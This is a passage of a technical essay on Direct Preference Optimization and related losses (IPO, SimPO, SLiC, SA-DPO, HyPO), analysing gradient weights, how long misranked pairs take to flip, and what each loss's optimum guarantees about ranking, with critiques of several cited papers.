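The squared gradient norm a is constant only in a very simple model. With only two possible responses, each with one adjustable score, a would always equal 2. In a language model, a differs between pairs and changes during training. Longer responses probably have a larger a because their gradients sum over more tokens, and this would partly offset the larger reference errors that tend to come with length.

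Real models also train on many pairs at once. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) accounts for this in its gradient-flow analysis, where an update on one pair changes the margins of others, especially those with similar internal representations.

The choice of optimiser may matter most. Language models are usually trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. If the weights of all pairs fall together, Adam restores much of the lost speed. If it cancelled the decline completely, flip times would follow the values in the last column of the table (1, 4 and 10), and the exponential slowdown would disappear. Adam can't do the same for a single pair whose weight has fallen while others in the batch still have large weights, because it rescales their combined gradient and not each pair's contribution to it.

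Xu and colleagues treat Adam as rescaling time without changing the shape of the growth curve. They fitted the single-pair equation to a DPO run on Qwen3-8B, and it accounted for 85% of the variance in the margin over 2,000 steps. This supports the predicted shape but provides little evidence for the formula's absolute times. By the end of the run, Δθ had risen by about 1,540 relative to the reference model, which at β = 0.1 is a reward margin of 154. If a is constant, reaching a margin of 5 takes 152 units of time, while reaching 154 takes about e^154 units, a 67-digit number. No constant rescaling of time makes both compatible with an ordinary training run.

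So the flip times do not predict how many training steps a pair needs to flip. The more robust results are the starting weight of 1/2, the weight of σ(−βc) at the flip, and the order in which otherwise similar pairs flip. How much a large reference error delays correction in practice depends on the optimiser and on how many other pairs' updates have already faded.

### Premature satisfaction

Yuan and colleagues illustrate premature satisfaction with an example in which β = 1, Δref = −3 and Δθ = −1. Training has raised Δθ by 2, so the reward margin is +2 and the gradient weight is σ(−2) = 0.119. The model still gives y_l about 2.7 times the probability of y_w, but the pair's weight has already fallen by about three quarters from its initial value of 0.5.

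This weight is a poor measure of the remaining mistake, because it changes with the reference model even when the mistake stays the same. In the table, only the reference model varies, with β = 1 and Δθ = −1 in every row.

| Δref | Reward margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | +2 | 0.119 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.731 |
| +3 | −4 | 0.982 |

The trained model makes exactly the same mistake each time. Its weight varies eightfold because DPO counts progress from a different starting point.

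The gradient shrinks exponentially when the reward margin is large but only gradually near zero, whereas Yuan and colleagues describe it as shrinking exponentially as soon as the margin turns positive. With the same log-ratios and β = 0.1, the margin is 0.2 and the weight is still 0.45. Getting the weight of 0.119 at β = 0.1 requires, for example, Δref = −30 and Δθ = −10. At β = 0.01, the value in their comparison of DPO with HyPO, it requires −300 and −100. Long responses can produce errors of that size, but at a low β premature satisfaction is a serious obstacle only for pairs with very large reference errors.

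Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, study the same region, where Δθ is above Δref but still below zero. They call it an undesirable solution space and argue that models can become trapped there because the gradient weakens as Δθ approaches zero. "Trapped" is too strong for a pair that trains alone. Its weight throughout the region is at least σ(−βc), which is small but positive, so the pair leaves the region after the flip time derived above unless training ends first. Yang and colleagues also write that a strongly negative Δref makes the gradient small. This is not true at the start of training, when Δθ equals Δref and the weight is 1/2.

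### Cho's hinge-loss version

Kyunghyun Cho, a co-author of the paper by Chen and colleagues, approached the problem by replacing the smooth DPO loss with one that has a sharp corner. In the version that Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, analyses, two separate coefficients control the influence of the trained model and of the reference model:

hinge loss = max( 0, γΔref − βΔθ ).

This γ is unrelated to SimPO's target margin. Ordinary DPO uses the same coefficient for both. Cho separates them because two reference models can rank every pair identically and still differ in how extreme their probabilities are. Sharpening the reference distribution multiplies Δref by a constant, which would change the margin the trained model needs to reach a given loss, even though no ranking had changed.

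The hinge loss is zero, and learning on the pair stops, once βΔθ is at least γΔref. If the reference model misranks the pair, γΔref is negative, so the condition can hold while the trained model is still wrong. If the reference model is right, the trained model has to be right by a sufficient margin. Cho tabulates when learning happens for a very large γ and for γ = 0, which removes the reference model. Combined, the two tables look like this:

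| Reference model's order | Trained model's order | Very large γ | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | no learning | learning |
| wrong | right | no learning | no learning |
| right | wrong | learning | learning |
| right | right | learning | no learning |

When training starts from the reference model, the two models rank every pair the same way, so only the first and last rows apply. All the early learning then comes from pairs the model already ranks correctly if γ is very large, and from pairs it ranks wrongly if γ = 0. Cho finds learning from correctly ranked pairs a strange way to keep a model close to its starting point, and suspects that DPO works because of some mixture of luck, hyperparameter tuning and randomness.

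Cho presents the large-γ case as almost the original DPO, but in the original γ equals β. With that setting, the hinge loss starts at zero on every pair, so the model learns nothing. Cho also says, mistakenly, that the original logistic loss would start very close to zero and produce very little learning. It starts at 0.693 with a weight of 1/2, and Kruzhilov's measurements show the expected gradient at the first step.

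Putting Cho's two coefficients into the logistic loss gives −log σ(βΔθ − γΔref), which is ordinary DPO when γ = β. The starting weights below are for β = 0.1 and a reference log-ratio of +20 or −20.

| γ | Weight on a misranked pair | Weight on a correctly ranked pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| β (ordinary DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2β | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Cho's tables correctly show which way γ shifts the emphasis. Ordinary DPO lies at the midpoint and favours neither group at the start of training.

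Yang and colleagues prove that the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, Δref − Δθ) as β goes to infinity, which is Cho's hinge loss with equal coefficients. In this limit, the loss reaches zero once Δθ reaches Δref, which is negative for a misranked pair. At the values of β that developers commonly use, the loss bends gradually over tens or hundreds of units of Δθ, so the hinge approximates it poorly at the beginning of training and better for pairs whose reward margins have already grown large.

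### Which pairs DPO emphasises

This seems to contradict a common description of DPO as a loss that concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong. The description comes from the original paper, where Rafailov and colleagues label the gradient weight "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong". *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), which extends preference optimisation to rankings of several responses, repeats the label word for word.

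The label is accurate, but the reward estimate in question is DPO's implicit reward, which is wrong when the reward margin is negative, not when Δθ is. The two conditions pick out different pairs, as the gradient weights of the four earlier examples at β = 0.1 show:

| Δref | Δθ | Trained model's order | Reward margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −25 | wrong | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| −20 | −12 | wrong | +0.8 | 0.31 |
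| −20 | +3 | right | +2.3 | 0.09 |
| +20 | +12 | right | −0.8 | 0.69 |

The last pair gets the largest weight, more than twice that of the second pair, even though the model ranks the last pair correctly by a wide margin and the second pair incorrectly. DPO does give any single pair more weight when Δθ is lower, so the usual description holds for one pair over the course of training, but not for comparisons between pairs with different reference log-ratios.

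## What minimising the loss guarantees about ranking

If all raters prefer the same response, a fading update only delays the correction of a misranked pair, because enough training will take Δθ past zero. But raters often disagree, and the DPO loss then has its minimum at a finite value of Δθ. For some pairs, the model still gives the worse response more probability at that minimum, so even fully minimising the loss wouldn't correct them.

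### Where the minimum lies

Chen and colleagues locate the minimum in their Theorem 3.1. Let α be the share of people who prefer y_w, and suppose that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Imagine that the dataset contains a great many labels for the pair, a fraction α of them for y_w and the rest for y_l. With m for the reward margin, the average loss on the pair is

−α log σ(m) − (1 − α) log σ(−m).

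The first term falls as m rises and the second grows, so the minimum lies where they balance:

1. The derivative with respect to m is −α σ(−m) + (1 − α) σ(m).
2. Because σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m), this simplifies to σ(m) − α, which is zero when σ(m) = α.
3. Solving for m gives m = log( α/(1 − α) ).
4. Since m = β(Δθ − Δref), the policy log-ratio at the minimum is

Δθ = Δref + (1/β) log( α/(1 − α) ).

RLHF has the same optimum. The log-ratio of its best policy is Δref plus 1/β times the reward difference, which is log(α/(1 − α)) under Bradley-Terry.

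Suppose that 70% of people prefer y_w and β = 0.1. Minimising the loss then puts the model's log-ratio 8.5 above the reference model's. If the reference model misranks the pair with a log-ratio of −20, Δθ ends at −11.5, and the perfectly trained model still gives y_l about 100,000 times the probability of y_w. Its reward margin is +0.85, which is the optimal value for 70% agreement.

At this optimum, the reward margin is positive whenever a majority prefers y_w, so reward accuracy is 100%, but ranking accuracy can be much lower. A pair with reference error c changes order only if log( α/(1 − α) ) > βc, or equivalently α > σ(βc). The next table gives the required agreement α.

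| Reference error c | Agreement needed at β = 0.1 | Agreement needed at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 51% |
| 20 | 88% | 55% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 62% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 73% |

A pair can be corrected only if the share of dissenting labels is below 1 − σ(βc), which is also the gradient weight at the flip. The two are equal because, as Δθ approaches zero, each label for y_w pushes it up with a weight of only σ(−βc), while each label for y_l pushes it down with a weight of σ(βc). When the error is large, σ(βc) is close to 1, so a small share of dissenting labels is enough to keep the pair from flipping.

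### Idealised and observed accuracy

The formula uses the reference log-ratios and the raters' votes to calculate the ranking accuracy a perfectly trained model would have, so no model has to be trained. Chen and colleagues call this the idealised ranking accuracy. They calculated it on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, which records four votes per pair. A unanimous vote would make the shift infinite, so they added 0.001 to the losing side's share. They didn't know β for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the lowest, median and highest results. The table leaves out pairs with tied votes.

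| Model | Observed, raw | Idealised, raw | Observed, per token | Idealised, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |

The gap between observed accuracy and the median idealised accuracy ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that real training ends far from the theoretical optimum.

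The raw idealised figures look too high to follow from the formula. Without ties, four votes split 3–1 or 4–0. At β = 10, the formula raises Δθ by 0.1 for a 3–1 split and by 0.7 for a 4–0 split. Raw log-ratios between responses of ordinary length are often in the tens, so such small shifts should change few rankings. The supervised Zephyr model ranks 41.5% of these pairs correctly, and the optimum at β = 10 should score only a little higher, not 90%. The per-token figures are more plausible because per-token log-ratios are much smaller, but they describe the optimum of a length-normalised loss, not that of ordinary DPO.

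Yang and colleagues calculate that, for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback with β = 0.1, a model that fully minimised the loss would still misrank 45.5% of pairs, giving an idealised accuracy of 54.5%. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7, and the reward shifted them by only 0.20 on average. Three reference models deliberately made worse by fine-tuning on rejected responses misranked between 53.2% and 60.1% of pairs, and fully minimising the loss would correct at most 0.3 percentage points of that.

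This estimate is probably too pessimistic. A shift of 0.20 at β = 0.1 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry means that 50.5% of raters prefer the better response. Raters agree more than that in most preference datasets. The rewards are more likely on a scale that doesn't match the Bradley-Terry model. If the reference log-ratios are roughly normally distributed, 75% agreement on every pair would shift them by 11 and leave about 37% misranked. With 95% agreement, the shift would be 29 and about 23% would stay misranked. These are rough estimates for one model and dataset, but they suggest that at β = 0.1 even the exact optimum can misrank a substantial share of pairs. Some of the low ranking accuracy observed in practice may therefore come from the objective itself rather than from incomplete training.

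### When each pair has one label

Most datasets give each pair a single label. Chen and colleagues warn against treating that label as unanimous agreement, because estimating α takes more votes. But with one label, the loss on the pair is −log σ(m), which keeps falling as Δθ rises, so no finite Δθ minimises it.

"The optimum of DPO" can therefore mean two things. The population optimum, which would require unlimited labels on every pair, leaves the 70% pair at Δθ = −11.5. On a training set with one label per pair, the minimum of the loss lies at infinity, where the model ranks every pair in the labelled order, regardless of Δref. This includes pairs whose only rater was in the minority. If 70% of people prefer one response, a randomly chosen rater will choose the other 30% of the time.

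An actual run ends up somewhere between these two optima. The model can't fit each pair independently, so conflicting labels on similar pairs partly cancel out. Developers also tend to stop training when the validation loss is lowest, and fitting the quirks of individual labels raises that loss. How close a run gets to either optimum has to be measured. In the flip experiment on HH-RLHF, each pair has only one label, so it is impossible to calculate how many of the uncorrected pairs the population optimum would have corrected.

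Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO from 2023, has its minimum at a finite Δθ even on single labels. It penalises the squared distance between Δθ − Δref and a fixed target k, so its minimum on a single label is Δθ = Δref + k. Chen and colleagues show that a pair stays misranked at zero IPO loss if the reference model favours the wrong response by more than k. When raters disagree, the shift shrinks to (2α − 1)k. With k = 5 and 70% agreement (α = 0.7), the shift is 2.

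### Does DPO match RLHF only when the ranking is right?

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as another way to optimise the RLHF objective. Yang and colleagues argue that this equivalence is conditional. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The RLHF optimum has a log-ratio of Δref + Δr/β, where Δr is the reward of y_w minus the reward of y_l.
2. If Δref is at or below −Δr/β, this optimum fails to give y_w more probability, although raters prefer it.
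3. The DPO loss always falls as Δθ rises, so DPO keeps pushing the pair upwards.
4. On such pairs the two methods therefore pursue different goals. They optimise the same objective only if the RLHF optimum ranks every pair in the data correctly.

They call this last condition an implicit assumption of DPO's derivation and state the result as Theorem 3.5. They argue that when the condition fails, DPO optimises only for an advantage over the reference model.

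Steps 1 and 2 are correct and follow from Theorem 3.1. The problem is in step 3, which holds for any pair whose labels all name y_w, whatever the reference model does. For a pair with Δref = +5, α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum is +13.5, which ranks the pair correctly, but DPO would still push Δθ past it if every label named y_w. If this drift breaks the equivalence, it does so for correctly ranked pairs too. If the data contain labels in both directions in the right proportions, DPO stops at the RLHF optimum on every pair, including the misranked ones.

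The same problem appears in the proof. The first half shows that the RLHF optimum minimises the DPO loss when the condition holds. The second half shows that, for a pair that fails the condition, raising Δθ slightly above the RLHF optimum lowers the DPO loss. But this calculation never uses the fact that the condition fails, so it would also apply to a pair that meets the condition, contradicting the first half. The contradiction arises because the second half counts only labels that favour y_w.

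When 70% of labels favour y_w, the reward margin at the RLHF optimum is 0.85. Raising Δθ by 5 at β = 0.1 increases the margin to 1.35. The loss on labels for y_w falls from 0.36 to 0.23, but the loss on labels for y_l rises from 1.20 to 1.58. The average loss, weighted 70 to 30, rises from 0.611 to 0.635 because the RLHF optimum is the minimum. This calculation does not depend on Δref.

Yang and colleagues concede much of this in their appendices. They write that the substitution of rewards in DPO's derivation is valid whether or not the optimum ranks the pair correctly. They also say that RLHF ranks y_l higher on the same pairs, and describe this as the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. They still see RLHF as more transparent, because a developer can trace the misranking to the penalty or the reward model and adjust it, whereas a DPO loss curve doesn't reveal the problem.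 They are right about the loss curve, but β has the same effect on the optimum of both methods, and the average reward and KL divergence in an RLHF log don't show the order of a pair either.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what the objective should be. The RLHF objective is to maximise average reward while limiting drift from the reference model, and it doesn't require y_w to be more probable than y_l. Yang and colleagues add a constraint to RLHF to enforce that order. This is a coherent goal, but it has to be justified by the benefits of ranking pairs correctly, since DPO's derivation contains no hidden error.

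DPO and RLHF have the same population optimum, but they can produce different models in practice because ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of responses with few labels each, while RLHF learns from newly generated responses.

### Losses that stand in for ranking error

Gradient descent can't optimise ranking accuracy directly, because the error on a pair is a step function of Δθ, which is 1 if the order is wrong and 0 if it is right. Moving Δθ from −12 to −11, for example, leaves the error at 1. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the tie, where it doesn't exist, so it doesn't show which way to move Δθ.

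Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a function that changes smoothly with the score and is easier to minimise. DPO's logistic loss and IPO's squared loss are both surrogates. A surrogate is useful only if making it small also makes the real error small, a property statisticians call consistency.

Classical results establish consistency for the logistic loss when the model can represent any function at all. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask whether it survives when the choice is limited to a particular class of models, such as neural networks. They look for a bound of the form

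excess ranking error ≤ Γ( excess surrogate loss ),

where "excess" means the amount above the best that the class can achieve. (The full statement also contains correction terms, which vanish in the example below.) Γ is a function that never decreases. For the bound to be useful, Γ has to be close to zero when its input is, so that a nearly minimal loss guarantees a nearly minimal error.

The ranking error here is measured on the score that the loss trains. For DPO, the difference in that score between the two responses is the reward margin, β(Δθ − Δref), so the error is one minus reward accuracy. Even if this error were guaranteed to be zero, Δθ could still have the wrong sign, as it does at the population optimum.

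### The negative result

Theorem 4.3 of Mohri and Zhong makes three assumptions about the class of models:

- For any pair and either label, some model in the class ranks the pair correctly.
- The class contains a model that gives every response the same score. For DPO this is the reference model itself, whose reward margins are all zero.
- For any small number ε, there is some pair on which every model's score difference is less than ε. They call this equicontinuity, though it is weaker than the standard mathematical property of that name.

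Under these assumptions, any valid Γ is at least 1 everywhere. Because an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound is vacuous.

The proof uses a single pair that no model in the class can separate by more than ε, labelled so that a tie counts as an error under the paper's convention. Some model ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest possible error is 0. The constant model ties the pair, so its error is 1. With ε = 0.01, the constant model's logistic loss is 0.693, and no model in the class can get below 0.688, so the constant model has an excess loss of only 0.005 despite an excess error of 1. Shrinking ε brings the excess loss as close to zero as we like, while the excess error stays at 1.

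Mohri and Zhong say that modern language models satisfy the third assumption because they are continuous. But they also prove an exception, Theorem 5.5. It applies when the set of pairs is finite, their labels are certain, the model can rank them all correctly, and its logits (the raw scores behind its token probabilities) can be multiplied by any constant. Scaling up the logits then makes every reward margin as large as required. With a single label per pair, the DPO loss approaches its minimum of zero only as these margins go to infinity, so driving it to zero produces perfect rankings.

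The theorem and the exception can't apply to the same class. If some model separates a pair slightly, and the class also contains scaled-up copies of that model, then no pair stays within ε for every model. Later in the paper, Mohri and Zhong describe language models as having unbounded logits. The negative result therefore matters mainly when something limits how far scores can move, such as a short training run or an update to only a few parameters.

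The paper's abstract also overstates the theorem in claiming that the ranking error can be arbitrarily high when the surrogate loss is zero. Any pair with a reward margin at or below zero has a DPO loss of at least 0.693, so the share of such pairs can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. At an average loss of 0.07, at most about 10% of pairs can have the wrong reward order, and at a loss of zero, none can. The theorem is about loss close to the best achievable, which may be far from zero.

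No comparable limit exists for Δθ, because the loss at which a pair flips depends on its reference error.

### Why they ask for a target margin

Mohri and Zhong propose restoring the guarantee with a target margin γ. They first consider models that separate every pair by at least γ, for which the logistic loss gives a useful bound that tightens as γ grows. But realistic neural networks can't meet this requirement, because a continuous model that prefers one response on some prompts and the other response on different prompts has to pass through a tie as the prompt varies between them.

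They therefore put the margin in the loss and leave the models unrestricted. With Φ for the surrogate, they replace Φ(m) with Φ(m − γ). A pair in the wrong order now has a loss of at least Φ(−γ), which for the logistic loss with γ = 1 is 1.31 instead of 0.69. Their Theorem 6.2 states that

excess ranking error ≤ excess shifted loss / Φ(−γ) + approximation gap.

The approximation gap is the loss that remains when even the best models can't reach the target. This description again omits correction terms. If a model can rank every pair correctly and scale its scores freely, the gap goes to zero.

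This result is weaker than their claim that a margin is necessary for consistency. In the example behind Theorem 4.3, where no model can separate the pair by more than 0.01, setting γ = 1 gives an approximation gap of 0.994. The excess loss of the constant model contributes the remaining 0.006, so the bound still allows an error of 100%, now mostly because of the approximation gap. The same form of bound also holds with γ = 0, so the theorem doesn't establish that a positive margin is required. They also note that the shift doesn't help with the exponential loss, because e^(−(m − γ)) is e^(−m) times a constant, which cancels.

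A target margin can still change the sign of Δθ on some pairs. With 70% agreement and γ = 0.7, the population optimum of the shifted logistic loss has a reward margin of 1.22 instead of 0.85. At β = 0.1, this puts Δθ 12.2 above its reference value instead of 8.5. The larger increase corrects a reference error of 10 but not one of 20.

### Ordering losses by their tails

When a model's scores have a limited range, the choice of surrogate affects the size of the approximation gap. Suppose that no score difference can exceed K, and that the target γ is larger than K. Mohri and Zhong compare the loss at the model's limit with the loss at a tie:

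ρ = Φ(K − γ) / Φ(−γ).

A smaller ρ allows a stronger guarantee. The result depends on the loss's tail, meaning how fast it grows as a pair becomes more badly wrong. The logistic loss eventually grows in a straight line. The polynomial hinge losses, max(0, 1 − m)^k, grow as the k-th power of the error. For K = 2 and γ = 4, the ratio comes out as follows:

| Loss | Growth in the tail | ρ |
|---|---|---|
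| Hinge (k = 1) | linear | 0.60 |
| Logistic | linear | 0.53 |
| Squared hinge (k = 2) | quadratic | 0.36 |
| Cubic hinge (k = 3) | cubic | 0.22 |

Mohri and Zhong place IPO close to the squared hinge and conclude that losses with heavier tails are better for models of limited capacity. However, the ordering applies to the upper bounds on the errors, not the errors themselves. A model that scores every pair at its limit of +2 ranks them all correctly, so its error is zero in every row.

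They also write that ρ falls to zero for the polynomial losses as the target γ grows, but their formula for these losses, (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k, tends to 1 for a fixed K. At γ = 100, the cubic ratio is 0.94. The ratio also tends to 1 for the logistic loss and for bounded losses, which level off on badly wrong pairs. An unreachable target weakens the guarantee for all these losses, and heavier tails only slow the weakening.

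To test the ordering, Llama 3 8B was trained on HH-RLHF with a target margin of 1, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. That set was deliberately kept small. After 550 steps, average accuracy over five runs was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge, which matches the order the theory predicts. But HH-RLHF has one crowdworker's label per pair, and no model should be able to predict such labels 99.7% of the time on new pairs. The accuracies are therefore best read as measuring how closely each loss fits the training labels, including the mistaken ones. A heavy tail gives the largest updates to pairs whose labels differ most from the model's ranking, so it also gives large updates to mislabelled pairs.

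### Structure-aware DPO

A single target margin demands the same lead whether two responses differ completely or are near-paraphrases. Mohri and Zhong argue that this makes models invent differences between equivalent answers. Their alternative, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), scales the target with the distance d between the responses:

SA-DPO loss = −log σ( β(Δθ − Δref) − s·d(y_w, y_l) ),

where s sets the overall size of the target. The distance can come from text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), from the number of edits that turn one response into the other, or from the difference between two scores of a trusted reward model.

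At the start of training, the gradient weight is σ(s·d), so distant pairs get larger updates than similar ones. Because this weight doesn't depend on Δref, SA-DPO initially gives a misranked pair the same weight as a correctly ranked pair with the same distance.

The supporting theorem, Theorem 6.6, doesn't quite cover the SA-DPO loss. It concerns a version that divides each pair's loss by Φ(−s·d), which the SA-DPO loss does not do. This division gives more weight to similar pairs, so a pair with a target of nearly zero would count about 2.3 times as much as one with a target of 1.4.

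In the first experiment, Mohri and Zhong trained Llama 3 8B on 100 pairs of almost identical responses. DPO finished with a loss of 0.170 and a reward margin of about 1.70, and SA-DPO with a loss of 0.003 and a margin of about 6.32. SA-DPO therefore separated the synonyms much more than DPO did, which seems to contradict Mohri and Zhong's interpretation that DPO struggles to separate synonyms while SA-DPO relaxes the requirement to do so. Ordinary DPO has no target margin to relax, and adding s·d can only increase the lead required.

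The offset also seems too small to explain the difference. The pairs had a normalised edit distance below 0.1, and s was 5, so if the distance in the loss was similar, the target was below 0.5. In the single-pair calculation, a target of 0.5 would raise the margin from 1.70 to about 2.05 in the same training time, far below 6.32. Some other difference between the runs probably contributed.

The experiments on real preference data are more informative. The researchers split test pairs at the median semantic distance into "distinct" and "ambiguous" halves and averaged accuracy over five runs. The "hard" subset contains the 20% most ambiguous pairs.

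| Model and data | Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| | ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| | hard | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Argilla DPO-Mix-7k | distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| | ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

By the paper's definition of ranking error, these figures would be reward accuracies for DPO and SA-DPO. Those two columns can be compared with each other but not with SimPO's, because SimPO's score is a per-token likelihood. None of the figures measures how often Δθ has the right sign.

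SA-DPO beats DPO by about two points on each half and by 11 on the hard subset. These figures imply that SA-DPO did no better than DPO on the other ambiguous pairs. If the hard subset is a fifth of all test pairs, DPO ranked about 80% of the remaining ambiguous pairs correctly and SA-DPO about 76%. If the hard subset is a fifth of the ambiguous half, the figures are about 75% for DPO and 74% for SA-DPO.

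The comparison also lacks a DPO run with a constant target of 0.7, which would have shown whether the gains come from adapting the margin to distance or from having any margin at all. Mohri and Zhong chose s so that SA-DPO's average target matched SimPO's fixed target of 0.7, but SimPO can't serve as the control because it also drops the reference model and normalises for length.

The Qwen2.5 7B models trained with SA-DPO and DPO also answered 200 conversational prompts, and PairRM, a model built to compare responses, preferred SA-DPO's answer 58.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 65%, so the result favours SA-DPO but is compatible with a very small advantage. PairRM was the only judge, and the test doesn't show whether the improvement came from better ranking, because SA-DPO changes the update size on every pair whose responses differ.

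## Losses that remove, clip or offset the reference

DPO corrects misranked pairs slowly because it measures progress from Δref, which is below zero for such a pair. Several other losses leave out Δref, clip it at a minimum value or add a target margin to it. This can greatly shorten the flip time, but it also changes how far training moves the model from its starting point.

The single-pair calculation of DPO's flip time also works for these losses. With u = βc, βΔθ starts at −u and has to rise to zero at a speed of β²a times the gradient weight, so the flip time in units of 1/(β²a) is the integral of 1/weight from −u to 0. This time is near u if the weight stays near 1, but exponentially long if the weight shrinks exponentially.

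### Leaving the reference out

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), a method from 2023, applies a hinge loss to the model's own log-ratio:

SLiC hinge = max( 0, g − βΔθ ),

where g is a target margin. (The original has no β, which appears here to keep the units the same.) The gradient weight is 1 until βΔθ reaches g and 0 afterwards, so a misranked pair gets full-sized updates all the way and flips after a time of exactly u. The full SLiC loss also includes a supervised term that keeps good responses probable, which this calculation ignores.

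The reference-free logistic loss, −log σ(βΔθ), is DPO with Δref set to zero. Its weight, σ(−βΔθ), is at least 1/2 while the model misranks the pair. Since 1/weight = 1 + e^(βΔθ), the flip time is u + 1 − e^(−u). Subtracting a target margin g inside σ raises the weight to σ(g − βΔθ) and shortens the flip time to u + e^(−g)(1 − e^(−u)).

Offset DPO adds a target margin g to DPO, which makes the flip time u + e^(−g)(e^u − 1). The table compares all of these losses. Its weights are for the same pair as before, with Δref = −20 and β = 0.1, so u = 2.

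| Loss | Weight at start | Weight at flip | Flip time, u = 0.5 | u = 2 | u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 8.4 | 152 |
| DPO with g = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 4.4 | 59 |
| Reference-free logistic | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Reference-free logistic with g = 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

A higher learning rate would shorten all the times in a table row by the same factor, so the growth along each row matters more than the differences down a column. When the reference error is ten times as large, DPO takes 133 times as long, the hinge loss 10 times and the reference-free logistic loss about 7 times. A target margin g divides the exponential part of DPO's time by e^g, but the time still grows exponentially with u. To match the reference-free loss on a pair, g would have to equal that pair's u.

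The losses differ much less when u is small. At β = 0.01, a reference error of 50 gives u = 0.5, and removing the reference saves only about a fifth of the flip time.

Removing the reference also changes where training ends when raters disagree. If 70% of labels favour y_w and β = 0.1, the reference-free logistic loss has its minimum at Δθ = +8.5, however the reference model ranks the pair. For the pair that the reference model puts at −20, DPO's minimum is at Δθ = −11.5, which is still the wrong order. Without the reference, any majority for y_w puts the pair in the right order at the minimum. The hinge loss has its minimum at Δθ = g/β for any majority, so a 51% preference leads to the same Δθ as a 99% one.

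### SimPO flips a different quantity

SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, combines the reference-free logistic loss with a target margin and length normalisation:

SimPO loss = −log σ( β[ log π_θ(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π_θ(y_l|x)/|y_l| ] − g ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The formula for the reference-free loss with a target margin still applies, but it gives the time until the per-token order changes, not the time until Δθ changes sign.

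In the earlier example, the preferred response y_w has 100 tokens and a total log-probability of −100, and the dispreferred response y_l has 40 tokens and a total of −60. The raw order is wrong by 40, but per token y_w leads by 0.5. With β = 2 and g = 1, SimPO's weight on this pair is σ(1 − 2 × 0.5) = 0.5. If training corrects the raw order by lowering y_l alone, the two totals tie when y_l reaches −100. By then the per-token lead is 1.5 and the weight has dropped to 0.12. SimPO's weight therefore shrinks before the raw order flips, much as DPO's does, because the pair was already correctly ordered on the per-token measure that SimPO uses.

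If the labels are swapped so that the 40-token response is preferred, the total log-probabilities rank the pair correctly by 40, but the per-token averages rank it wrongly by 0.5. SimPO gives this pair a weight of 0.88, although ordinary sampling already produces y_w more often than y_l.

When both responses have the same length, the per-token score and the sum rank them in the same order, so SimPO can be compared directly with DPO. For responses of 200 tokens, β = 2 on the per-token score is equivalent to β = 0.01 on the sum. A raw reference error of 20 then gives u = 0.2, and correcting the order takes 0.27 units under SimPO with g = 1 and 0.42 under DPO with β = 0.01. A somewhat higher learning rate would close that gap, so faster correction alone does not easily explain SimPO's better results.

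### IPO has a fixed stopping point

IPO keeps the reference but replaces the logistic curve with a square:

IPO loss = ( Δθ − Δref − 1/(2τ) )²,

where τ sets the strength of regularisation. Its target for Δθ − Δref is k = 1/(2τ), and the size of the update is proportional to the distance still to go. The update falls in a straight line as Δθ rises and is zero at the target. If Δθ overshoots, the loss pulls it back.

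For a pair with a single label and a reference error of c, the flip time in units of 1/(2a) is log( k/(k − c) ). With τ = 0.01, k is 50, and the flip time is 0.11 for an error of 5, 0.51 for an error of 20 and 2.3 for an error of 45. The time goes to infinity as c approaches 50, and a pair with an error of 50 or more never flips. At τ = 0.05 the limit is 10, so the pair at −20 stops at Δθ = −10 however long training continues. DPO would eventually flip this pair if all its labels agreed.

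When only a fraction α of labels favour y_w, the limit drops to (2α − 1)k. With k = 50, correcting a reference error of 20 requires more than 70% of labels to favour y_w.

### HyPO ignores the reference only when it is wrong

Yuan and colleagues proposed a compromise in February 2026. Their Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO, changes one term of the DPO loss:

HyPO loss = −log σ( β(Δθ − max(0, Δref)) ).

On pairs that the reference model ranks correctly, the clipped loss is ordinary DPO. On misranked pairs it is the reference-free logistic loss, with the same flip time of u + 1 − e^(−u). Yuan and colleagues also allow a nonzero threshold γ in place of the zero inside the maximum, and a smooth version of the maximum that has no corner. Win rates changed little across the thresholds they tried around zero.

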